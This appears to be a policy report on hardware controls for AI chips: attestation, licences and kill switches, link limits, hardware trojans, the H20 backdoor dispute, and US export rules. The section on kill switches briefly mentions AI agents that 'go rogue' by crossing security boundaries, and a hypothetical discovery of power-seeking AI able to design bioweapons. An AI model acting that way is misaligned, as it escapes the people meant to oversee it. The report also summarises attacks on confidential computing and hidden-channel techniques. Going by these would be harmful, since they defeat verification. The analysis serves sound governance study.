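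An operator can also split a training run into separate jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. A verifier therefore needs a complete list of chips, a record of every job on each one, and a way to tell which jobs belong to the same model.

Baker and colleagues outline a design in which secure boot is always on and lets the chip load only system software that issues a certificate for every job. The owner could not delete a certificate or avoid creating one. The software would still have to identify a model even if its owner had deliberately disguised the weights. A disadvantage for the host state is that its own engineers could no longer install system software that the verifier had not approved.

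Scale is another obstacle. Eight protected chips are enough to run many models, but the largest training runs use many thousands. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect that each machine in a cluster could prove its share of a run and a verifier could combine the hashes. They leave open how to handle machines that report false information.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates the technical readiness of each of the 20 mechanisms in the taxonomy on a four-point scale. The examples below are the mechanisms closest to attestation, with some older methods for comparison.

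| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Attestation built on today's commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant operation counts, proof of training, workload attestation |
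| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Several governments jointly approving each training run |

The ratings come from a review of published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The rating for workload attestation now looks too low at small scale. Ansari published the taxonomy in April 2026 but relied on older reports that confidential computing could not span several AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell systems can do this. The prototype from Chantasantitam and colleagues had also appeared three months before the taxonomy. The low rating still fits large clusters and owners who attack their own hardware, and treaties would have to deal with both.

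Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A domestic regulator can combine imperfect evidence with its power to search offices and fine companies. A treaty body has little of that power over a state, so it needs much stronger evidence from the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have it between about 2031 and 2034. By then, Ansari warns, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, and the few states that could now require such meters may no longer be able to.

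Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of on-chip verification, one of six layers in their study. Two of the others use devices outside the chip, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Features inside the chip offer the clearest view of what it computes, because every other layer relies on inference from outside. But the same chip has to run the work and report on it, and its makers have commercial reasons to favour speed over security. If a flaw is in the hardware, replacing the chip may be the only fix. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

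### When the host owns the building

Confidential computing protects best against people who control a machine's software. Its makers generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude them too. The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital renting chips from a large cloud company, because the company would lose its customers if its technicians tampered with servers. But it is poorly suited to verification when a government wants to deceive a foreign verifier and has the machines in its own building for years.

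In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, using physical access to a server and equipment worth less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Some of these were attestation keys from fully updated machines. The researchers then used them to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing as well, so that AI work could run unprotected while appearing protected. Other researchers had published two similar attacks weeks before. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

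Ansari argues that physical attacks are hard to scale, because even a powerful state could not take apart thousands of chips one by one. That is persuasive for attacks that alter each chip. But a signing key is data, so a thief can copy it and keep producing false reports until the maker learns of the theft and revokes the certificate. A verifier that relies on attestation from another state's data centre would therefore still want seals, cameras or surprise inspections to show whether anyone had opened the servers, even though attestation was supposed to reduce the need for such visits.

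The server's location also affects whose secrets are exposed to physical access. An Indian ministry that runs its work in an American company's data centre abroad cannot watch the server. If the server is in the ministry's own building, the ministry controls who comes near it, and a foreign company that has installed a model there has to worry about the security of the model's weights.

### What attestation gives the host

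A basic attestation report contains the chip's identity, firmware and settings, but no models or data. When a customer checks the report through Nvidia, the company may also collect the customer's IP address along with the chip's unique identity. Over time, these records could show Nvidia which chips are active and on whose networks. Proofs about workloads reveal more, because a hash shows whether two data centres are running the same model, though it does not expose the model itself.

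Attestation alone cannot stop a chip, but revoking the chip's certificate can come close. When Nvidia revokes a certificate, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The chip can still compute, but any service that must pass attestation to get its decryption keys will not restart. Revocation has a legitimate use against stolen keys, but an American order to revoke the certificates of a whole country's chips would make it a sanction. A ministry that holds its own decryption keys and runs its own verifier could ignore the revocation, though a foreign company whose model runs on the same chips probably would not.

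Nvidia and either Intel or AMD hold the keys at the top of the chain, wherever the verifier is. A host could negotiate for a say in revocations, or at least for notice and a stated reason. Inspecting the firmware would be harder, because attestation confirms only that it matches Nvidia's copy, not what it can do.

Even on these terms, a host has its own reasons to want attestation. Attestation lets the host detect firmware altered between the factory and the data centre. It also lets a foreign company's model run on the host's premises with the weights hidden from the host's staff and the host's records hidden from the company, so neither side has to trust the other completely. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes such an arrangement, in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect both a proprietary model and the customer's data. India could require the same evidence from companies that serve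 its citizens from abroad, to prove that the model answering a patient in Chennai is the one its regulators tested.

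## Usage controls: licences, limits and remote disablement

Usage controls take effect in the chip itself, by stopping it, slowing it or limiting which other chips it can work with. Location checks and attestation only provide evidence about a chip, and a person or government must then decide how to respond. No AI chip on sale is known to need a government's licence to keep running, and Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. But researchers have published designs detailed enough to show how long a host state's chips would keep working after a supplier withdrew permission.

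### A licence that runs out

Under offline licensing, a chip works until it has used up an allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents a tougher version that is part of the chip's circuitry. The process has five steps and uses a new random number for each licence.

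1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a message containing that number and a quota of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds the quota to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts or, in milder designs, slows down until it receives another licence.

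The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the request out of the building and bring the licence back on a storage device.

Petrie chose this arrangement because a smuggled chip in a shielded room would never receive a command to stop. A licensed chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its licence, a design engineers call a dead man's switch.

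Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages 40% of that, its total over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) is

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^21 operations

A licence for 10^21 operations therefore lasts about 29 days. If the issuer stops signing licences, a cluster of 10,000 such chips stops within about a month, but it may become useless for large jobs much sooner. If renewal dates are spread evenly, about 340 chips stop each day, and a training run that needs the whole cluster stalls as soon as the spares run out.

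A restart could also cut the month short. In Petrie's hardware design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a power failure during a dispute would stop the chip that day. In the firmware design, the chip can store several unused licences and loses only what remains of the current one. But an owner could then stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that the issuer require attestation that the chip has used its old licences before granting more.

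A chip working at 10% of its top speed would take nearly four months to use up the same licence. An issuer that wants the licence to end more predictably can limit time instead. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they closely track how long the chip has been used. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use up in under a week. A licence could also expire on a calendar date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back.

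In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the main security features required, including protection against reinstalling old firmware. Petrie thought the change would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licensed chip does not have to detect what kind of work it is doing. Two years later, Ansari still listed off-switches among the mechanisms that had no working prototype. The closest product is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra features on server processors, but those processors still work without a licence.

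### Limits on linking chips

A supplier concerned mainly about very large training runs could leave each chip running and restrict the links between chips. RAND's "fixed set" proposal lets the chips in an authorised group, or pod, exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. According to Ansari, one proposal set the outside limit below 1 gigabyte a second. A hospital could still run a model on its pod but could not easily combine many pods to train a much larger model.

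O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. Each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator can change the number it accepts. If the regulator lowers the cap, the chips reduce or cut their links at the next check. The cap is another kind of switch, because lowering it far enough would break a national cluster into small groups of machines.

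A fixed set gives the supplier less leverage after the sale, though the supplier might refuse to authorise replacements for broken chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that enough chips fail in large clusters to make replacement a particular challenge for this design. They also suggest that chips should disable themselves if they detect tampering or an unauthorised addition to the pod, so a false alarm could do the owner more harm at once than a refused replacement.

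Both limits become less effective as developers learn to train models over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. An owner might also tamper with a few chips and use them to connect pods, which is much cheaper than unlocking every chip.

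Estimates of readiness differ because they cover different kinds of limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the remaining research would take less than a year, but the fastest route they describe is to fit data centres with slower cables or keep pods physically apart. Ansari calls limits inside the chip speculative because no chip has them yet. Inspectors are needed to check slower cables, because an owner can swap them for faster ones.

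### Locks by place and orders to stop

A geographic lock disables a chip when it fails a location check, and can re-enable it when it passes a later one. A regulator can decide to disable the chip based on its timed replies, or the chip can estimate its own location and disable itself. O'Gara and colleagues say it is an open question how to keep false alarms from disrupting honest owners. Nvidia already sells the location check without the lock.

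Direct remote disablement stops a chip by sending it a command. The command could take effect within seconds on a connected chip, but it does nothing to a chip that never receives it. A smuggler can keep chips offline, whereas an Indian bank serving customers over the internet cannot easily do so. The command would therefore work better against lawful buyers than against the smugglers it is meant to stop.

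| Control | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Whether it can be undone | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation licence | The quota runs out | Days to months, or at a restart in some designs | Yes, with a new licence | On paper for AI chips; Intel sells a related scheme |
| Time licence | The date or cycle limit arrives | At the limit | Yes, with a new licence | On paper |
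| Fixed set | A chip tries to link outside its pod | At once | Only by authorising a new set | Fast pods are on sale; the limit is on paper |
| Adjustable cap | The regulator lowers the cap | At the next check | Yes, by raising the cap | On paper |
| Geographic lock | A location check fails | At that check | Yes, by passing a later check | The check is on sale; the lock is on paper |
| Direct disablement | Someone sends a command | Seconds if connected | Yes, unless the command does permanent damage | On paper |

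Ansari describes a design in which chips would permanently disable themselves by blowing microscopic internal fuses if they detected an intruder.

"Kill switch" can also refer to controls that act on software and are not a way to disable an exported chip. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes Sentry, which can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order that models costing at least $100 million to train be slowed or shut down.

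### Lost keys and false alarms

A thief who obtains the private key that signs licences can issue unlimited licences, so the control stops working but the chips keep running. A stolen key for direct disablement is far more dangerous to the host, because the thief could shut down every chip that obeys it and demand a ransom. With an adjustable cap, the thief could do either kind of harm by raising or lowering the limit.

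Losing the private key that signs licences is worse for chip owners than having it stolen. In Petrie's hardware design, the circuitry permanently contains the public key that checks each licence. If someone destroyed every copy of the matching private key, nobody could sign a valid licence again and the chips would be permanently useless. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the loss would be $300 million. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence, so that one theft is not enough to forge one.

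The firmware design avoids permanent loss, because the chip maker can install a new public key with an update. But this gives the maker power over the licence issuer. Anyone who stole the maker's signing key, or bribed an employee with access to it, could release firmware that ignored licences.

Ordinary faults could also deprive owners of the use of their chips. The hardware design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. Petrie expects the design to resist tampering because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. But because the chip depends on these blocks, a flaw common to all of them could stop legitimate work, and the owner could not fix it with a software update. For network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or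 couriers as a backup.

### The argument over an enforceable pause

Al Ramiah and colleagues want these controls to provide a "pause button" that governments could use to halt training runs above an agreed size. They argue that a treaty alone would leave each country worrying that others were secretly continuing. Under their plan, the issuer could renew licences automatically in normal times and refuse to renew them when the danger rose. This would apply even to chips that companies had already bought, including those without an internet connection. Petrie imagines a laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of designing biological weapons. Governments might then want to stop similar work everywhere before they had agreed how to regulate it.

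A basic licence, such as the one in Petrie's firmware design, only enables or disables a chip, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a hospital's work. An issuer could ask owners what they were doing and refuse licences to some, but it would then depend on the owners' honesty or on unfinished methods for attesting workloads. Refusing everyone would stop the dangerous run along with fraud detection, weather forecasting and medical research.

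Older chips would also keep working without licences. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. Even if every new chip required a licence from tomorrow, unlicensed chips would provide about a quarter of the total after 20 months, assuming owners retired none of them. A pause that began then would not cover that quarter.

Governments can also order a pause without any switch in the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests unplugging a data centre, or only its AI servers, and letting other states confirm this from its power use, thermal images or cameras. This works on existing chips and leaves the host in control of the power. The host could plug the servers back in, however, leaving other states with evidence of a violation but no means of stopping it. Chips that need a licence to run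 would stay off without one unless the host had found a way to unlock them. This advantage of licensing matters more if a breach could quickly become dangerous. If a forbidden run takes months, other governments have time to respond by ordinary means.

Opponents mainly fear coercion, and can cite a recent case. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied states lost access without notice, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

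The order shows that a supplier can cut off its allies at short notice without meaning to punish them. It concerned models, and its stated purpose was cyber security, so it does not show that Washington would switch off an ally's chips to win a trade dispute. A host could protect itself against another cutoff by running an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, in its own data centre, but not if the chips there also needed American licences.

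The risk of driving customers to other suppliers would discourage a government from abusing its power to disable chips if its supplier had close competitors. But Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, and a country with a halted data centre can't wait years for a rival to catch up. Defenders of licensing can argue more convincingly that the issuer need not be American. A licence from India's own regulator would not threaten India's sovereignty, though Washington would then have to trust that regulator to refuse licences for diverted chips.

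### What the host would be accepting

Licensing reveals less about a chip's owner than most forms of monitoring do. A licence request needs to include little more than the chip's identity and a random number, although frequent renewals would show the issuer how heavily the owner used each chip. A supplier might also ask for the owner's name, location and purpose. Even the random numbers could concern a defence laboratory with no outside connection. Petrie's hardware design sends out about 10 kilobytes of them, and the laboratory's security staff could not tell by inspecting the data whether it was random or contained encrypted secrets.

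The power to stop the chip is harder for a host to accept, because the issuer can use it simply by not issuing a new licence. Direct disablement requires someone to send a command, which the host can protest against. When a licence fails to arrive, the host may not know whether it faces a sanction or a backlog at the licensing office, and meanwhile its chips use up what remains of their current licence.

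The host also cannot switch to another licence issuer once it has bought the chips, because their circuitry or the maker's firmware determines whose signature they accept. The host would want to confirm that the chips contained no second key or hidden command. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips, but few buyers have the equipment to do this or the original designs to compare the images with.

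Longer licences would give the host more time to negotiate or find other suppliers, but they would weaken the pause. A one-year licence for an H100 at 40% use would allow about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. With 10,000 chips, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations before the issuer could stop it. With one-month licences, the issuer could stop the run after about a tenth of the work, but a ministry that depended on the same chips would have only a month to settle a dispute with Washington.

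## Why a buyer cannot easily check the chip

A ministry that buys 10,000 AI chips can test whether they run at the advertised speed. Testing for a hidden command is harder, because the command does nothing until someone sends it. If a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tried a trillion numbers every second would need about 10^19 years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities.

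The ministry would therefore have to inspect the inside of the chip, which for an H100 means 80 billion transistors and firmware that only Nvidia can sign. Even a perfect inspection would be out of date after the next firmware update.

### Taking a chip apart

The most direct check destroys the chip. Engineers strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the images. The industry already does this to investigate failures and settle patent disputes. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier must confirm that the chip matches the layout its designer declared, and that this layout matches the declared circuit. If the verifier also distrusts the designer, as an Indian ministry would if it feared American pressure on Nvidia, someone must search the declared circuit for back doors.

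A change to a chip can also be invisible in the images. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing. Every generation had cells that do opposite things but look the same, such as one that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. By swapping such cells, the researchers built a back door into Ibex, a small open-source processor. The back door gives attackers privileges they should not have.

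The most advanced of the four chip generations, 28 nanometres, had the most look-alike cells. AI chips use much finer processes, so they may well have even more. More expensive imaging might tell some of these cells apart. Designers can also avoid look-alikes at little cost, but a buyer can't make that design choice.

Because the test destroys the chip, a buyer can check only a sample. One chip may be enough if the whole batch has the same back door. If someone has altered 1% of a batch of 10,000, the buyer must destroy about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of testing an altered one. At $30,000 each, those chips are worth $9 million. If only ten chips in the batch are altered, a sample of 300 has about a one-in-four chance of including any of them.

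Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning different layers on separate copies of the chip, or by scanning only the security module. Scanning only the module leaves the rest of the chip unexamined, including any wiring that bypasses the module. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors also review designs and monitor the factories. That could work under a treaty, but an ordinary customer has no right to enter TSMC's factories or read Nvidia's designs.

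A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). The attacks it considered included malicious circuit blocks bought from outside suppliers and a different piece of silicon substituted inside the package, neither of which an update can repair.

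### Published firmware and open designs

Firmware is easier to examine than silicon if the maker publishes its source code, but anyone who reads the code still has to know that the chip runs it. A reproducible build can help. Outside engineers compile the published code with the same tools as the maker and should get exactly the same file as the maker did, apart from the signature. Attestation can then show whether the chip has loaded that file.

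Together, these two checks would expose a function that the maker secretly added after publishing the code, but not one built into the circuitry or one that a corrupted compiler adds to everyone's copy. Baker and colleagues also point out that the firmware takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might produce a false clean result. A verifier may therefore have to take a chip apart to read the memory that holds the first code it runs.

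An audit also covers only one version of the firmware. A host can keep that version by declining updates, but it then keeps any security holes the updates would have closed. Once it installs an update, it may be unable to return to the audited version, because the H100 appears to block reinstalling old firmware. The block helps protect against attackers who reinstall versions with known flaws.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secret key and checks the first code it runs. Google and its partners developed OpenTitan, while AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra for data-centre chips. An Indian university can search either design for flaws without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests extending these designs into a processor that checks whether an AI chip follows agreed rules.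 It also recommends that companies open the designs of their existing modules, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor.

Publishing a module's design does not prove that the chip depends on that module. Baker and colleagues warn that an open module could be a decoy, present on the chip but with no real control over it. The factory could also alter a trustworthy design. OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor, in which Dorschel and colleagues hid their back door.

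### Watching the traffic and cutting the connection

A host that cannot see inside the chip can still log every connection that leaves the building and block any destination it hasn't approved. In July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security similarly recommended checking device logs and watching for abnormal traffic. These measures would catch a chip that contacts an unfamiliar server, but they would miss a dormant function and might miss a message concealed in permitted traffic, for example in the tiny delays between packets.

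*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway meant to prevent hidden messages. The device cleans each packet, computes its hash and changes the timing of the hashes so that nobody can encode messages in the delays. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres so that each side can observe the components it distrusts. The two sides therefore do not need to trust the same processor.

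Watching the traffic between chips within a cluster is much harder. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so a monitor would have to examine random samples or process the data as it passed.

A laboratory can also disconnect its chips from all networks. While disconnected, they can't send reports or receive commands over a network. But disconnection does not stop a timer or a licence counter, and staff could carry a trigger into the building inside an update or a model file. For a defence laboratory, disconnection is probably still the strongest protection without the maker's help.

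### The H20 affair

In 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling chips with hidden functions. The accusation concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The US government stopped its sale to China in April, then agreed in July to license it again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025).

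Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The regulator based its concern on American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and on a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It cited no test of an H20.

Nvidia denied the charge that evening and later published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Much of the post argued against American proposals to require such controls, so Nvidia was addressing Congress as well as Beijing.

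By 12 August, despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). An account linked to state media called the chip unsafe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the denial in Taipei on 21 August. In September the regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia eventually stopped making the H20, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts.

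China was also suspicious of the H200, a more powerful chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let it buy. The American government wanted 25% of the revenue, which it could collect only if the chips passed through US territory on their way to China. Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that this detour made Beijing uneasy about tampering. No H200s had reached China by mid-May 2026.

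In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but reports differ on where the chips went. Tanna (2026), in *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*, says they entered mainland China. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, Beijing told companies to keep the chips outside the mainland but allowed them into Hong Kong.

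Security may not have been China's main concern. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said China wanted to direct investment to its own chip industry. Brookings agrees and adds that Chinese officials expected the US to change the rules again. Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20, but Nvidia could not prove there wasn't one. China could act on its suspicion because Huawei and others make AI chips there. India would have to give up most of its AI computing to do the same.

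### An open back door and a secret one

American agencies have built access for themselves into encryption equipment both openly and in secret. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, mainly for phones used in the United States, and acknowledged that officials could obtain each chip's key. Each call began with an access field that let officials recover that call's key, and the receiving chip refused calls without a valid field. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check on this field was only 16 bits long, so a caller could try random fields until a fake one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average.

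The flaw in the Clipper chip let callers keep the encryption and block government access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory chip controls, wrongly describes it as giving unauthorised access through the back door. The comparable failure in an AI chip would be a smuggler defeating a location check, rather than a criminal taking over a hospital's chips. Clipper also failed commercially. Only one commercial phone ever used it, because buyers knew about the back door and could refuse it.

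In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, including India and Pakistan. Its owners weakened the encryption in many of the machines, without telling the buyers, so that they could read the messages.

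The machines encrypted their owners' messages badly, and the agencies intercepted the messages on the way. Monitoring the machines' connections would not have exposed this, because the machines sent no secret reports. Switzerland's neutrality helped attract customers, so a middle power should be cautious about assuming that a chip from a neutral country is safe.

### When the supplier obeys its own government

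A supplier can cut off a customer without a hidden function by ending a service, either because a government tells it to or because it fears breaking a law. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for, although neither Indian nor American law required this. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

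Nayara could not have found this risk by inspecting Microsoft's software for back doors. A copy of its data elsewhere, software that ran without Microsoft's servers, or a contract that required notice would have helped. The same is true of the American order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Both suppliers acted in public, but that did not protect their customers.

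A government could also legally compel a chipmaker to add a function that an inspector had looked for and not found. Nvidia can truthfully promise that its chips have no kill switch today, but Congress could later require one. If a new law ordered the company to sign firmware with a licence check, every chip that installed the update would have that check. A host can refuse the update, but it would then miss later security fixes and its chips might fail attestation. Even a host that trusts Nvidia's engineers completely would therefore want a contract that separates security fixes from new restrictions.

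### Whether mandatory controls weaken the chip

Opponents of mandatory controls argue that these controls would make every buyer less secure, including American ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the US government and its allies use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in a location function might learn where sensitive chips were, or use the function to break in and disable them. Owners of older chips would remain exposed to the flaws for years. Nvidia calls a kill switch a single point of failure and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

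Supporters reply that location checks would use security functions the chips already have. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that Nvidia already sells attestation and that owners already collect data on temperature and power. A software update could add timed replies without changing the hardware, reading the owner's work or slowing the chip. The Fund also argues against Nvidia by citing the company's own statement that optional software controlled by the user is not a back door.

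That reply is strong for a simple timed challenge, but some risk remains. New software can have new flaws, and a database of chip locations would attract spies even if every chip were secure. The comparison with optional software also fails once the law makes the check compulsory, because the user can no longer turn it off.

The reply doesn't apply to licences and remote disablement. The fact that a chip already signs messages doesn't mean it needs anyone's permission to run. Adding that requirement would give thieves a key worth stealing and create a new way for ordinary faults to stop lawful work.

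Nvidia's argument also has a gap, because its chips already depend on a single company's signature. Someone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could sign a destructive update, and any owner who installed it would lose their chips. Requiring a second signature from the host state before its chips accept new firmware would reduce that risk. It would also stop the US government from changing the chips through Nvidia alone, provided the circuitry enforced the rule.

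## How American rules carry the controls abroad

American export law still applies to an AI chip after it has left the United States. Suppose Nvidia ships chips to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a company in Mumbai, which later sells some of them to a company in Hyderabad. The US Export Administration Regulations treat the first sale as an export, the second as a re-export and the third as an in-country transfer, and cover all three although no American takes part in the last two. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, destination, recipient and intended use.

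These regulations are also the most likely way for a hardware control to reach a foreign buyer. Congress has no practical way to make a data centre in Mumbai run a location check, but it can forbid Nvidia from selling it chips without that check.

### Foreign-made chips under American law

The regulations reach foreign-made goods in two main ways. The first depends on a product's American content. A server built in Taiwan is normally covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value (25% for most destinations). The second, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made. It covers an advanced chip with no American parts if the chip's designers used certain American software or its factory uses certain American equipment.

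The second rule limits what a middle power can gain by designing its own chip. India could commission a chip from TSMC and so remove Nvidia's keys and firmware from its data centres, but Washington would still have legal authority over where that chip went. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same method to more chip-making equipment and added controls on some high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Not every sale of a covered item needs a licence, but Washington can require one later by changing its own regulations.

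American officials cannot seize a chip in Hyderabad, but they can prosecute a seller who comes within reach of an American court. They can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, a blacklist that generally cuts listed companies off from controlled American goods. A company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips would then lose its supply of new ones.

### The Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

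In its last week in office, President Biden's administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by tier. The top tier, which could buy chips with few limits, included the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and France. India was in the middle tier with Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Poland and most of the rest of the world. The bottom tier consisted of arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence.

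Ordinary sales to each middle-tier country counted towards a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The cap for a whole country was therefore

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

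The cap did not include orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer, or purchases by companies that BIS had approved as validated end users. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could seek one approval for sites around the world, whereas an Indian company had to seek approval for each country, with a separate ceiling in each. An American cloud company could therefore expand in India more easily than an Indian one could expand abroad.

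JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that even in the favoured countries, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside those countries or let anyone outside them rent the chips over the internet. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first delivery.

Companies never had to comply with most of this. In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, officials complained that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including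 its control on the weights of advanced AI models.

The cap thus never stopped a shipment to India. But one administration ranked India below South Korea and Taiwan without a vote in Congress, and the next reversed that ranking, also without a vote.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The new rule deals mainly with computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since October 2023 Nvidia had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch, but the same company could rent someone else's chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

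BIS filed the text on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. Because it is an interim final rule, the public can comment only after it has taken effect, in this case until 19 January 2027. The most detailed account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

A supplier now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as coming from one of these places if its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is there. The embargoed group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, which in H100s is

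12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

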